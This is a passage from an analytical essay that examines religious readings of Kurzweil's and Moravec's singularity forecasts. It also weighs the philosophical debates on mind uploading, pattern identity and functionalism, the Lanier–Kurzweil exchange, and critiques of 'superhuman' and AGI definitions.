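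The match is closer for Moravec than for Kurzweil, who expects nanobots to repair the body for a long time before anyone leaves it. It fails for some of their colleagues, such as the British engineer Kevin Warwick, who, as Geraci himself notes, wants to keep the body and add computers to it. The forecasts also have no Last Judgement. In Revelation, God saves people according to how they have lived, while Kurzweil offers long life to anyone who survives until the technology arrives. In *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, the theologian Michael DeLashmutt (2006) calls the forecasts a "techno-theology" but points out that abolishing death is quite different from redemption; living forever would not in itself make anyone morally better.

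### Among the roboticists

Geraci also tried to find out who believes these ideas. He visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, and many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Many of the older staff had read *Mind Children*. Most of the graduate students had arrived after Moravec left, and quite a few knew the ideas from science fiction. In a survey that the website robots.net helped publicise, 30 per cent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one book of this kind. Hobbyists who choose to fill in a survey may not resemble professional engineers, and reading a book doesn't imply believing it.

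Geraci concedes that Western robotics research does not depend on these promises, but he thinks they matter because they shape what the public and governments expect. As evidence, he cites a 2008 special report on the Singularity in *IEEE Spectrum*, the main magazine of the engineers' professional body. Most of the report's contributors thought the event was very distant or impossible, and if sceptical articles count as signs of influence, his claim is hard to disprove.

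Geraci's comparison with Japan is better evidence that religion makes a difference. In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in made objects as well as in trees and rocks, and Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories installed their first industrial robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. Japanese engineers built some of the world's most advanced robots in this setting without promising an escape from the body, so the forecasts do not follow from robotics alone. But Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, and Geraci says the comparison needs considerably more data.

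He also calls transhumanism a religious movement, relying on the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as working out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. That definition would also cover much science fiction and most arguments about animal rights.

### A Jesuit's universe

In The New York Review of Books, the British philosopher John Gray drew other religious parallels with Kurzweil's work. The idea that a person is a spark of consciousness in a mortal body reminded him of the Gnostics, who thought souls were serving a sentence in a dark material world. The waking universe reminded him of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who believed that matter was becoming ever more conscious and would culminate in a single self-aware being, which he called the Omega Point. The Catholic Church forbade Teilhard to publish the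 book setting this out, and it appeared only in 1955, after his death.

In *Theologies of Information*, the artist and critic Chris Wiley (2017) lists six stages in Teilhard: the Earth, life, brains, humankind, a web of thought around the planet, and cosmic consciousness. He says that Kurzweil's six epochs mirror them almost perfectly, but this overstates the match. The striking agreement is in the final stage. Matter, life and brains come in that order in any natural history, and Kurzweil's next two epochs, technology and the merger with machines, are not on Teilhard's list, though they contain most of what Kurzweil forecasts.

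Wiley also reports that *The Singularity Is Near* never mentions Teilhard in its six hundred pages. Technology writers discussed Teilhard a great deal in the 1990s, so Wiley thinks Kurzweil must have known of him and finds the omission significant. Gray sees no sign in Kurzweil's work that he knew of Teilhard. The omission alone doesn't establish whether he did.

Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, thinks Kurzweil got his sixth epoch from the physicist Frank Tipler. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler adopted the Omega Point by name from the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, identified it with God, and predicted that intelligence would colonise the universe and resurrect everyone who had ever lived. If Krüger is right, this connects the end of Kurzweil's history with Teilhard's theology, but not his chart of the price of computation.

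Gray says that such affinities do not by themselves invalidate Kurzweil's arguments. His main objection is to Kurzweil's account of evolution. Natural selection, as Darwin understood it, has no goal. Kurzweil gives it the goal of increasing order, treats more order as progress, and makes promoting that progress the purpose of human life. Biology supports none of these steps. This objection is good whether or not Kurzweil's ideas resemble Teilhard's.

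### Progress, providence and myth

Krüger looks for the wider source of the forecasts in American ideas of progress. French writers of the eighteenth century often set progress against the Church, but many British and American writers saw it as God's plan. Joseph Priestley, a chemist and clergyman, thought people had a duty to improve the world with the abilities God had given them. Americans also linked progress to the frontier. The Puritans had seen the edge of settlement as the border between a moral world and a wilderness, and in the 1840s believers in "manifest destiny" thought the nation had a divine mission to push that border west. Krüger thinks the Singularity is a last frontier of this kind, which people cannot see beyond but machines can cross.

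Scholars have long disputed whether the idea of progress is Christian salvation in disguise. The German philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that modern philosophies of history had taken over the Christian story and removed God from it. Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied that the idea of progress had developed independently, out of experiences such as the slow success of astronomy. In his view, modern thinkers inherited questions from Christianity, such as where history as a whole is heading, and felt obliged to answer them with ideas not designed for the job. This could explain much of Kurzweil's religious tone, since anyone who tries to say how the universe will end and what will happen to the dead will probably sound religious, wherever the answer comes from.

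In *Technological Singularity*, the Czech cyberculture scholar Petr Mareš (2026) reads the forecast as a myth with four motifs: a prophecy, a crisis of identity, an in-between phase and a moment of salvation. He borrows the in-between phase from the anthropologist Victor Turner, who studied rituals in which people have lost their old status and not yet gained a new one. Mareš also includes the pessimists, treating the "AI paradise" and the "cyber-apocalypse" as opposites that sustain each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky has been on both sides. In 1996 he wanted people to hasten the Singularity, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

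A reading that covers both outcomes gives no reason to favour either, and Mareš says that whether the Singularity will happen is not what matters. But he also expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two extremes, and nothing in the study of myth supports this. One of the two stories could be right, or both could be wrong without the truth lying between them.

### Ali's objection

Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University in Britain, accepts much of Geraci's reading but objects that it leaves out race. Geraci wrote that Apocalyptic AI reflects "our traditionally religious concerns". Ali (2019), in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, asks who is included in "our". Geraci discusses the wish to leave the body without considering race, although European colonisers identified other peoples with the body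 and themselves with reason. Geraci also says little about Islam, which Christians for centuries cast as the enemy in their apocalypses. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk whose scheme of three ages greatly influenced later prophecy, saw an Antichrist in Saladin, the Muslim ruler who took Jerusalem. Columbus shared Joachim's outlook and hoped to free the city.

Ali's own explanation centres on "White Crisis", the term he uses for periods in which white people feel that others are challenging their dominance. Europeans once defined themselves as human and the peoples they colonised as less than human. As more people successfully claimed to be human, Ali argues, transhumanism set a higher standard, so that white Westerners could become transhuman while everyone else remained merely human. He calls Apocalyptic AI a strategy for preserving white dominance, "albeit perhaps merely rhetorical",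 and says the crisis contributed to transhumanism but was not its only cause.

Geraci and Robinson welcomed the article as a powerful criticism that showed how important critical race theory was to their field. In an extract from his later book, published by ThePrint as *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, Geraci writes that apocalyptic thinking spread through medieval Europe especially as Europeans dealt with Muslims.

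Ali is right about the omission, but his talk of a strategy is much harder to accept. Most prominent singularitarians may well be white, male and Western, as he says, but this does not show what purpose their forecasts serve. The dates also fit his claim poorly. Ali places the crises around the early twentieth century, the 1960s and the years of Brexit and Donald Trump's first election, whereas the four books by Moravec and Kurzweil that Geraci relies on came out between 1988 and 2005. To support his claim, Ali would need the kind of mechanism that Elster demanded, one that explains how the threatened group's interest led to the spread of the forecast.

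### The same test for Marx and the climate

Stated loosely enough, most of Geraci's elements fit any hopeful forecast about medicine. In the early 1950s, a doctor might have predicted that a vaccine would soon free children from polio. That prediction includes a suffering world, imminent deliverance, and bodies altered so that the disease can no longer harm them, and it came true in 1955.

Some verbal parallels are equally weak evidence that transhumanist forecasts are religious. Kurzweil writes that the Singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot compares this to a prayer in which Anselm of Canterbury, an eleventh-century monk, says much the same about the light in which God dwells. But the sun is an obvious image for something overwhelming.

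Marxism fits the template well. In his *History of Western Philosophy* (1945), Bertrand Russell equated the proletariat with the elect, the Communist Party with the Church and the revolution with the Second Coming. Marx himself used the word "alienation", and he expected communist society to develop in two phases. Ali cites the historian Norman Cohn's judgement that no prophetic system had influenced Europe more than Joachim's until those of Hegel, Auguste Comte and Marx. Marxism lacks new bodies and the return of the dead, though some Marxists imagined new bodies. In 1929 J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and communist, described brains in cylinders that exchanged thoughts without speech and might eventually turn into light.

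Warnings about climate change fit the religious story less well, but the novelist Michael Crichton still called environmentalism a religion in a 2003 speech, with an Eden, a fall from grace and a coming judgement day. Climate scientists promise no paradise or new bodies, and they say that the outcome depends on what people do. They have also been right about the main point, since the planet has warmed about as much since the 1970s as most of their models projected. By contrast, Marx expected revolution in the most advanced capitalist countries, but it came in Russia.

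So the template fits one forecast that largely failed and another that has largely succeeded. A reader can't use it to tell them apart, because it leaves out the evidence for each.

Moravec and Kurzweil remain distinctive in predicting that individuals will escape death, that the dead will be simulated, and that the universe will turn into mind. Few secular forecasts contain even one of these predictions. The predictions belong to the claim that people will escape the limits of biology, and to the sixth epoch beyond it. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion contains none of them, so someone who removed every religious element from Kurzweil's books would still have to answer Good's argument.

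### What the futurists reply

Kurzweil answers the charge in *The Singularity Is Near*. He admits that expecting the Singularity has apparent similarities to expecting the transformations that religions foretell, but says he was not looking for a substitute for faith. He began charting technological trends to time his inventions, since a product will fail if it arrives before its parts are cheap enough. He in turn criticizes traditional religion, which he thinks has mostly taught people to see the tragedy of death as a good thing, a habit they may keep when it is no longer necessary.

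This plausibly explains his curves, since Kurzweil ran technology companies and an inventor has good reason to watch the price of computation. It doesn't explain his other claims. An inventor can decide when to launch a reading machine without predicting that the universe will wake up. Kurzweil has also spoken of re-creating his dead father, and he writes that evolution moves towards infinite knowledge, beauty and love, qualities people have attributed to God, although it "never quite reaches this ideal". According to Mareš, he still insists that his conclusions are scientific, and told an interviewer that the transformation would come through many small steps. That does answer people who picture a single moment. First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, posted the day before one preacher expected the Second Coming, places the Singularity "at a specific moment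 in time", whereas Kurzweil defines it as a period.

James Hughes, a sociologist who has helped lead the transhumanist movement, accepts much of the critics' argument. *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) treats singularitarianism as a modern form of millenarianism, the belief that a coming transformation will end the present order and bring a perfect one. Moravec warns that an entity that fails to keep up with its neighbours is "likely to be eaten", and that this may be the usual fate of humans who stay too long on Earth. Hughes reads this warning as an example of the "left behind" theme, with damnation for late adopters.

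But Hughes does not think the pattern is specifically Christian. In a Buddhist text, a future Buddha rules a world without war or want, in which people live for 80,000 years. Hughes says that every millennial prophecy he knows of promises both a better society and longer, healthier lives. He also traces transhumanism to Enlightenment thinkers, including Condorcet and Benjamin Franklin, who hoped that reason and science would one day conquer death. He reports a 2007 survey of members of the World Transhumanist Association, in which more than nine in ten expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention, and about two-thirds called themselves atheists, agnostics or something similar. Only a minority of transhumanists expected the Singularity by 2050. The survey shows that the most apocalyptic forecast is a minority view within the movement, but it does not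 refute Geraci, who never said that transhumanists believed in God.

Hughes is a partisan from the movement's left wing, and he complains that libertarians and singularitarians took over the association's board in 2009. Still, he quotes the other side, using a Wikipedia list that he presumes a singularitarian wrote. According to the list, the Singularity differs from the Rapture partly because humans will cause it, its outcome is uncertain, insiders have no privileges and unbelievers suffer no revenge. The point about revenge is fair, as is the one about uncertainty for singularitarians like Vinge. The point about insiders is doubtful, since Hughes finds that most singularitarians expect to be among the lucky ones.

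Some transhumanists happily accept the comparison with religion, so critics who point it out tell them nothing new. The Mormon Transhumanist Association teaches that the Singularity parallels the Millennium of Mormon prophecy, and that resurrection may be a task people have to perform for one another. Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist formerly of the European Space Agency, founded the Turing Church around the hope that future science will bring back the dead. He sees the religious appeal of such ideas as a strength, because people need hope and he thinks science can honestly offer it. Bostrom, by contrast, avoids the word "singularity" partly because of its almost millenarian associations.

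### Descent and truth

Scholars who want to show that one text copied another look for shared mistakes and odd details, because two authors can easily reach the same sensible idea independently. The wish for a longer life in a better world is therefore no evidence of borrowing, since it appears in a Buddhist text and almost anyone afraid of dying would share it. The idea of a universe that culminates in a godlike mind is much better evidence, because it is unusual and could plausibly have reached transhumanists from Teilhard through Tipler. Geraci's comparison with Japan gives some support to a broader Jewish and Christian influence on what Western readers find attractive, but none of this evidence shows that Kurzweil would have projected a different technological trend if he had grown up in Japan.

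Even where a forecast does descend from a religious story, rejecting it for that reason would be the genetic fallacy. Geraci avoids this, saying that his argument holds whether or not the predictions are accurate.

A critic might instead argue statistically that many people have announced a date for the transformation of the world, and so far they have all been wrong. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return in 1844. If Kurzweil is grouped with them, his chances look poor. But he also belongs with the engineers who extrapolate hardware costs, and they have often been right. Miller calculated his date from the Book of Daniel, and nothing that happened before 1844 could correct it, while a forecast of hardware costs can be checked against prices every year. The record of failed prophets is a reason to distrust Kurzweil's claim that human life will change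 beyond recognition in the 2040s, but it has much less bearing on whether a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029.

Hughes puts the likeness to more practical use. In an earlier essay, whose abstract appears in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), he warns that each type of millenarian thinking brings its own biases. Believers overestimate or underestimate the risk of catastrophe, and some become fatalistic. A reader who knows this can check whether a forecaster has dismissed an obstacle or stopped asking what people could do differently, and some forecasters will have done neither.

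## The mind as information and the body as a limit

In the ancient apocalypses, God gives the saved new bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expect no such help, so they need some other way for a person to outlast a failing brain. They find it in information, with an argument that has three steps:

1. A person is a pattern of information and activity, not the particular matter that carries it.
2. The same pattern could run on other hardware, such as a computer.
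3. People could therefore lose their bodies and go on living.

Philosophers dispute all three steps. Critics of ideology also object that people who learn to see themselves this way will care less about bodies and what an economy does to them.

### Moravec's surgeon

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) imagines a patient lying awake in an operating room with his skull open. A robot surgeon scans a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface of the brain and writes a computer program that behaves as the clump does. The surgeon connects the program to the surrounding tissue through relays and gives the patient a button that substitutes the program for the neurons while he holds it down. If he notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump. Eventually the whole brain has been replaced without the patient ever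 losing his train of thought, and the surgeon installs the computer in a new body.

Moravec considered this a real and desirable prospect. He expected superintelligent machines to overtake people in every area, and he wanted to keep up with them. He thought a mind in a computer could think a thousand times faster, store backup copies of itself and travel by laser beam. Joe Strout, who kept an early website about uploading, was less confident about the surgery. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* (Strout, 1994) calls it a neat idea whose complications "boggle the mind".

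The button is also a weaker test than it looks. If the program sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the neurons sent, the patient will say that nothing has changed, even if part of his experience has vanished, because those signals control what he says. The button can show that the surgeon has copied the clump's behaviour, but not that the patient's experience has survived.

Moravec contrasts two views of what a person is. On the "body identity" view, a person is the matter of a particular body and dies if that matter is lost. On his own "pattern identity" view, a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body. He calls the rest "mere jelly" and holds that a person survives if the process is preserved.

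### One person, two bodies

To defend pattern identity, Moravec imagines a transmitter that takes a person apart atom by atom and sends a description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate from local atoms. If two receivers pick up the signal, two people walk out, and Moravec says that both are the original, just as a sentence is the same sentence in every book that contains it. They then have different experiences and so become different people. In his view, it would be murder to kill one of them a year later, though killing one at the moment of arrival would destroy nobody.

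The comparison with a sentence has a problem. Philosophers distinguish a type, such as the sentence, from its tokens, the printed copies. A pattern can be a type with many tokens, but the person who dreads being killed on arrival is a token, and it may not comfort him that another token is walking out of the other receiver. The two arrivals also can't both be the traveller. If they were, they would be the same person, yet one could be asleep while the other was awake.

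Kurzweil is much less sure than Moravec. *Who am I?* (Kurzweil, 2002) starts from the fact that the body keeps replacing its molecules, and Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. He then imagines that someone copies him in his sleep and tells him in the morning that his old body is no longer needed. He would object, so the copy, "Ray 2", is not him, and destroying the original would be the end of him. Gradual replacement has the same result, a new Ray and no old one, so it must also be the end of him. But nature gradually replaces his matter all the time, and he seems to survive. Kurzweil leaves this puzzle unsolved, and in a dialogue in the 2005 book he still treats it as a mystery why his consciousness belongs to this particular person.

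*Kurzweil on Self*, a post on Joho the Blog, objects that it is a fallacy to conclude from the body's changing matter that the self is merely form. The water in a stream changes, but more water always replaces it. The example shows that a pattern can outlast particular molecules, but leaves open whether it could continue in a quite different material, as uploading requires.

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) examines arguments for and against the view that a person survives uploading. In one argument against it, a man called Dave is uploaded without harm to his brain, which leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and friends. If DigiDave is not Dave in this case, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave, so uploading that destroys the brain looks like death.

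Chalmers then argues for the opposite conclusion. Suppose a surgeon replaces 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. Dave surely survives the first month, and if each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's, he survives all hundred. The process could take hours or minutes instead of months, and no speed seems fast enough to kill him, so it seems he would survive instant uploading too.

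At least one of these arguments must be wrong. An optimist about uploading can answer the first with the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that strict identity is not what matters. Dave would then survive as both BioDave and DigiDave, although he is identical to neither. A pessimist can answer the second by saying that the intermediate stages preserve a person, so he survives a gradual change but not a sudden one. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards optimism about instant uploading but would still hesitate to try it.

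Other philosophers are divided too. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that included a case in which a machine destroys a person and builds a duplicate. 38 per cent leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent towards the view that the person dies. The same organisers asked about uploading itself in a 2020 survey, and about 54 per cent leaned towards death and 28 per cent towards survival.

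Even if pattern identity is correct, Moravec offers less than the immortality that critics attribute to him. He expects uploaded minds to exchange memories and skills until people mostly remember other people's experiences and the idea of a separate "you" becomes fuzzy. In his view, anyone who lives long enough will change into something else, so the survival of individual people is a side matter.

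### How information lost its body

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who first trained as a chemist, read about Moravec's surgeon in *Mind Children* and called the scene "a roboticist's dream that struck me as a nightmare". She wondered how an intelligent man could believe in it. To answer that question, Hayles (1999) traces in *How We Became Posthuman* how people came to think of information as separate from any material form.

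An important part of this history took place at the Macy Conferences, where mathematicians, engineers, biologists and social scientists met between 1946 and 1953 to discuss cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1948 Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, defined the information in a message by how improbable the message is. A message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so one of eight equally likely messages carries three bits. This definition suited a telephone company because the number of bits doesn't depend on what the message means or whether it arrives by lamp, wire or handwritten note. Donald MacKay, a British physicist, proposed a rival definition that included the change a message makes in the person who receives it. That change is hard to measure, and Shannon's definition prevailed.

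In Hayles's account, researchers took a definition of information designed for telephone lines and used it to describe living things. She divides this history into three periods. Until about 1960, researchers mainly studied systems that keep themselves stable, as a thermostat does. They then turned to systems that include their own observer, and from about 1985 to virtual worlds. By the 1990s, people commonly believed that information could pass unchanged from one material to another. Hayles finds this ironic because information has become so powerful only through an enormous material base of cables and machines, which people overlook.

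Her history shows that the picture of bodiless information had a beginning and that people could have chosen another, but not that the picture is false. It also exposes a gap in Moravec's argument. He compares a person to a message, and Shannon's theory establishes that one can measure a message without considering what carries it. But Shannon never claimed that a person is a message, so anyone who makes the comparison has to defend it on other grounds.

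In *My Mother Was a Computer*, Hayles says that advocates of mind uploading inherited their mistake from the liberal tradition, which identified the self with the mind and treated the body as its container. She was therefore not defending that older picture of the human being. This places her in critical posthumanism, a school that questions the idea of a self-contained human subject and opposes transhumanism, although some writers call Kurzweil a "posthumanist" too. Her nightmare was a culture of people "who regard bodies as fashion accessories rather than the ground of being", and she hoped instead for people who would enjoy information technology and still accept that they are finite.

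In *The other digital dualism*, the technology writer Nicholas Carr quotes David Golumbia, a critic of computing culture, as saying that singularitarians secretly agree with René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. Carr also cites a 1992 remark by the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who divided people into a "metabolic thing", the monkey that walks around, and an "intelligent thing" made of ideas and culture, and thought only the second was valuable.

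Moravec, at least, is open about his dualism. He says that pattern identity has "clear dualistic implications" and puts the word "dualism" in his title. His dualism differs from Descartes's, because for most of the essay he treats a mind like a program, which needs a computer to run on but not a particular one. He wonders only towards the end whether a mind might need no hardware at all, and he declines to pursue the idea. Hillis's remark makes a separate claim by ranking the mind above the body. Someone could agree that a mind might run on a computer and still value the body.

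### Bendle's data and Anders's shame

Bendle uses Hayles's history to make a political argument. Applying Althusser's idea that an ideology addresses people and gives them a role, he argues that the forecasts lead people to "misrecognize themselves" as augmented beings and potentially as digitised information. They fail to recognise that they are embodied, live at a particular time in history, and take part in a highly exploitative economy. He suspects that the all-powerful system they are waiting for is a disguised picture of the computerised global market, to which people have already given up control over much of their lives.

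Bendle's evidence comes from magazines, films and the transhumanists' own literature. It shows that the picture of the mind as information and the body as a limit was widespread and respectable around 2000, but not that it changed how anyone thought about work or pay. Physical work already makes workers aware of their bodies, so if the picture affects anyone's politics, it more likely affects the people who design and finance the machines. Bendle offers no evidence about them either.

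Bendle is more persuasive when he asks what the improvements are for. Transhumanists looked forward to thinking a million times faster, and he wonders what this would add to love, care or empathy. He also cites the prediction in Kurzweil's 1999 book that people without implants will be unable to take part meaningfully in conversations with people who have them. Bendle asks what would become of citizenship in such a society, and who would decide whether feelings still counted as a qualification for it. These questions need an answer whether or not the picture of the mind is correct.

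Günther Anders, a German Jewish philosopher who studied under Husserl and Heidegger, described the wish to become a machine decades before Kurzweil did. In the first volume of *The Obsolescence of Humanity* (1956), he wrote of "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel in front of the excellent things they have made. People seem faulty next to these things because they were merely born rather than designed. Anders thought that people therefore wished to be products themselves. They even envied mass-produced goods such as light bulbs, which, unlike people, can be replaced with identical copies when they break.

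Some readers of Anders see Kurzweil's hopes as a more cheerful version of the same dream, but the idea fits Moravec better. Moravec's backup tapes would make a person replaceable, like a light bulb, and his stated reason for uploading is that machines will outdo us. Kurzweil writes with more pride than shame, since he regards the machines as a human achievement and part of what humans are. Much of what both men want also has a more ordinary explanation than shame at having been born. People replace a worn-out hip, for example, because they want to walk.

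### Lanier and Kurzweil

The best-known debate about this picture of the mind was between two inventors, Jaron Lanier and Ray Kurzweil. Lanier, a computer scientist who had helped to create virtual reality, thought many of his colleagues had accepted a dogma, which he called "cybernetic totalism". In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) listed six of its beliefs and objected to each. He chose the title to reassure readers that he still loved computers; the missing half would have described the culture he preferred. Kurzweil (2001) replied in *One Half of an Argument*.

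| Belief on Lanier's list | Lanier's objection | Kurzweil's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality | The ideal computers of theory don't exist, and real ones break for reasons nobody can always analyse | Some complex software, such as the programs that land aircraft, hardly ever fails |
| People are no more than such patterns | A machine can pass for a person because people have lowered their standards | No machine has yet passed the test Turing described, and computers can already imitate clusters of neurons |
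| Experience doesn't exist or doesn't matter | Even an illusion is an experience | He agrees with Lanier |
| Something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity and culture | Evolution never invented the wheel, so thought may involve something more | Evolution produced people, who invented it, and he doesn't expect intelligence simply to evolve inside a computer |
| Faster hardware will bring better software | Software grows slower and more bloated as hardware improves | Programmers' productivity doubles about every six years |
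| Computers will soon overwhelm everything else, perhaps around 2020 | Bad software will prevent it, and people will remain responsible for what happens | The hardware will be ready by 2020, the software by about 2030, and the Singularity will come around 2040 or 2050 |

Kurzweil rejects the label "totalist" but accepts one of Lanier's six objections. He calls consciousness the most important question about what exists, and says no instrument could detect it without philosophical assumptions built in.

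Lanier and Kurzweil argued longest about software. Lanier's laptop had once taken an hour to index its files, and ten years later a far faster laptop took all night, because the amount of data had grown faster than the machine's ability to move it. Kurzweil invited him to try working on a fifteen-year-old computer. He recalled that a speech-recognition program with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 in 1985, and that by 2001 a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words. He accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people absorbed in today's difficulties to underestimate how far their field will go. Kurzweil already expected to get the software of intelligence by copying the brain, although he added that this wasn't the only route. Lanier had said that readers could judge his doubts about software separately from his views on the mind. He was right, because later software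 is direct evidence about those doubts but has little bearing on his views on the mind.

Lanier asked readers to imagine a "circle of empathy" that each person draws around everything they think deserves respect and rights. He left computers outside his own circle and admitted that this was ultimately a matter of faith. Kurzweil asked whether Lanier would put neurons inside it, and where he would draw the line if a computer could imitate one neuron and then a cluster. He complained that Lanier assumed his conclusion, like the philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program could ever amount to understanding. But Kurzweil also assumed that a device that imitates what a neuron does has everything about the neuron that matters.

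Lanier argues that when a judge in a Turing test can't tell the machine from the person, the machine may be very clever, or the judge may have become less perceptive. He wrote that Americans were already making themselves stupid so that software would seem smart, by taking out unnecessary loans to improve the credit ratings that crude programs calculated for them.

Kurzweil and Chalmers both predict that people will come to accept artificial minds as conscious. Kurzweil expects this to happen once machines show all the subtle signs of feeling, and he says that this is a political and psychological forecast, not something science could verify. Chalmers thinks that people with partly uploaded friends and relatives will stop doubting that uploads are conscious. Both may well be right about what people will believe, but if Lanier is right that people adjust to their machines, the belief would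 spread whether or not it was true.

Lanier also feared that the rich would buy near-immortality and become almost a separate species. Kurzweil replied that falling prices would soon make such technologies almost free. Both agreed that the future was in human hands, but Kurzweil insisted that "our hands" included our technology.

### "Superhuman" at what?

Few people who talk about AI in the 2020s mention uploading, but Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the word "superhuman" still reflects the same low view of human beings. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) describes questioning Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who warns that people may lose control of "superhuman" AI, at a conference in September 2023. She asked how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely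 by solving problems faster. For Bengio, the word meant that AI would beat people at a "vast array of tasks". Vallor objects that this treats a human being as a versatile machine for completing tasks.

Vallor points out that nobody calls a cheetah superhuman, although cheetahs outrun us. In her view, Superman deserves the name because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more intensely. She connects the narrower use of "superhuman", which means only outperforming people, with industrial employers who regarded workers as inefficient machines and with schools that train children to produce expected answers. She grants that computational theories of the mind are not bizarre, but she worries that people who hear themselves described as slow pattern-matchers will start to live that way.

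Vallor's point about the word "superhuman" is only partly right. People have long called chess programs superhuman and meant only that they play better than any person, and she gives no direct evidence that the word makes anyone think less of teachers or nurses. Her argument also doesn't cast doubt on the forecast. She says herself that if one defines a human being by tasks, the arrival of a machine that performs them better is "almost mundane". She shares Bengio's concern about unreliable systems in defence and infrastructure, where a system can be dangerous without being able to grieve. In her book *The AI Mirror*, which Comment's *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves* reviews, she did claim that AI systems "can't think their way out of a paper bag", but that claim about their ability has dated quickly.

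Definitions of artificial general intelligence raise the same problem more precisely. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that describes something and evaluates it at the same time, as "healthy" does. Nobody can define such a concept without deciding what is worth having. They find several decisions of this kind in well-known definitions:

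- OpenAI's charter asks for systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which ranks other work lower. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed with Michael Bhaskar to test whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million.
- A framework by Morris and colleagues leaves out physical tasks. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested the opposite, a machine that could walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee.
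- Most definitions count results and ignore how the machine gets them, so consciousness plays no part.
- Many treat intelligence as skill in reaching a goal, whatever the goal is. A machine that could question its instructions would not count as more intelligent for doing so.
- Most test a single system on its own, although people do much of their thinking together.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that every definition of AGI involves values. They object when experts present a choice among values as technical and make it without the people whom the machines will affect. In Geuss's terms, that would be passing off a value judgement as a statement of fact. The choice of definition matters for the forecasts too, because a machine could meet OpenAI's standard and still fail to make coffee, and people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may agree about everything the machine can do.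 But once someone has chosen a standard, whether a machine meets it is a question of fact that doesn't depend on the values behind the choice.

People also change what they count as intelligence in response to machines, in both directions. *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* complains that we are coming to define intelligence as whatever AI can do. Kurzweil made the opposite complaint in 2001, that people stopped calling something intelligence as soon as a machine could do it.

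### What superintelligence requires

Many philosophers think a mind might run on a computer because they are functionalists, though critics often write as if only an ideology could lead someone to that view. Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of the role it plays. Pain, for example, is roughly whatever state results from injury and makes a creature wince and avoid the cause. An octopus can be in pain although its nervous system is very unlike ours, and on this view a suitably organised machine could be too. In the 2020 survey, about a third of the philosophers leaned towards functionalism, more than towards any other account of consciousness.

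Chalmers defends a version of this view by returning to gradual replacement. As circuits replace the neurons, consciousness must either vanish suddenly, fade, or remain. A sudden loss is hard to believe, because it would have to happen when the surgeon replaced one tiny component. If consciousness fades, some people will have lost the experience of colour or sound while sincerely insisting that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience, and concludes that consciousness remains. He infers that it depends on organisation and not on material. He thinks consciousness is like a computer, which remains a computer when simulated, rather than a storm, which is not wet when simulated.

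The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, which nobody has shown for a whole brain. It also relies on our finding one sort of error incredible. Biological theorists, who think only living things can be conscious, may reply that the patient with Moravec's button would make this error. Functionalism therefore remains contested, but it is hardly a sign of contempt for the body. A functionalist can hold that hormones, muscles and the gut are part of the organisation that makes up a mind, and even Moravec's definition of a person mentions the process going on in the body as well as the head. Functionalism is also compatible with more than one metaphysics, since Chalmers himself believes that consciousness is something beyond the physical facts.

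The steps of the uploading argument also need different kinds of support. If neurons do something that no computer can imitate, a faithful computer copy of a brain is impossible. If a computer can imitate them but functionalism is false, the copy might talk and work like the original but feel nothing. If functionalism is true, the copy would be conscious but might still be somebody else. Chalmers points out that a perfect twin would have the same organisation without being him.

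A forecast of superintelligence doesn't depend on treating the mind as information or the body as a limit. Bostrom defines superintelligence by what it can do and explicitly doesn't require it to think as people do. Engineers might build one without copying a brain, just as they built aircraft without copying feathers. Golumbia, though hostile to the singularitarians, says that machines are already more intelligent than people in the usual senses of the word but lack minds.

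The picture of the mind matters much more to Kurzweil's claim that this will turn out well. In his forecast, people merge with AI by connecting their brains to the cloud. This could be a way for people to grow if a person is a pattern that can spread into new hardware. But if a person is a living animal, the cloud is a machine the animal is connected to, which somebody else may own.

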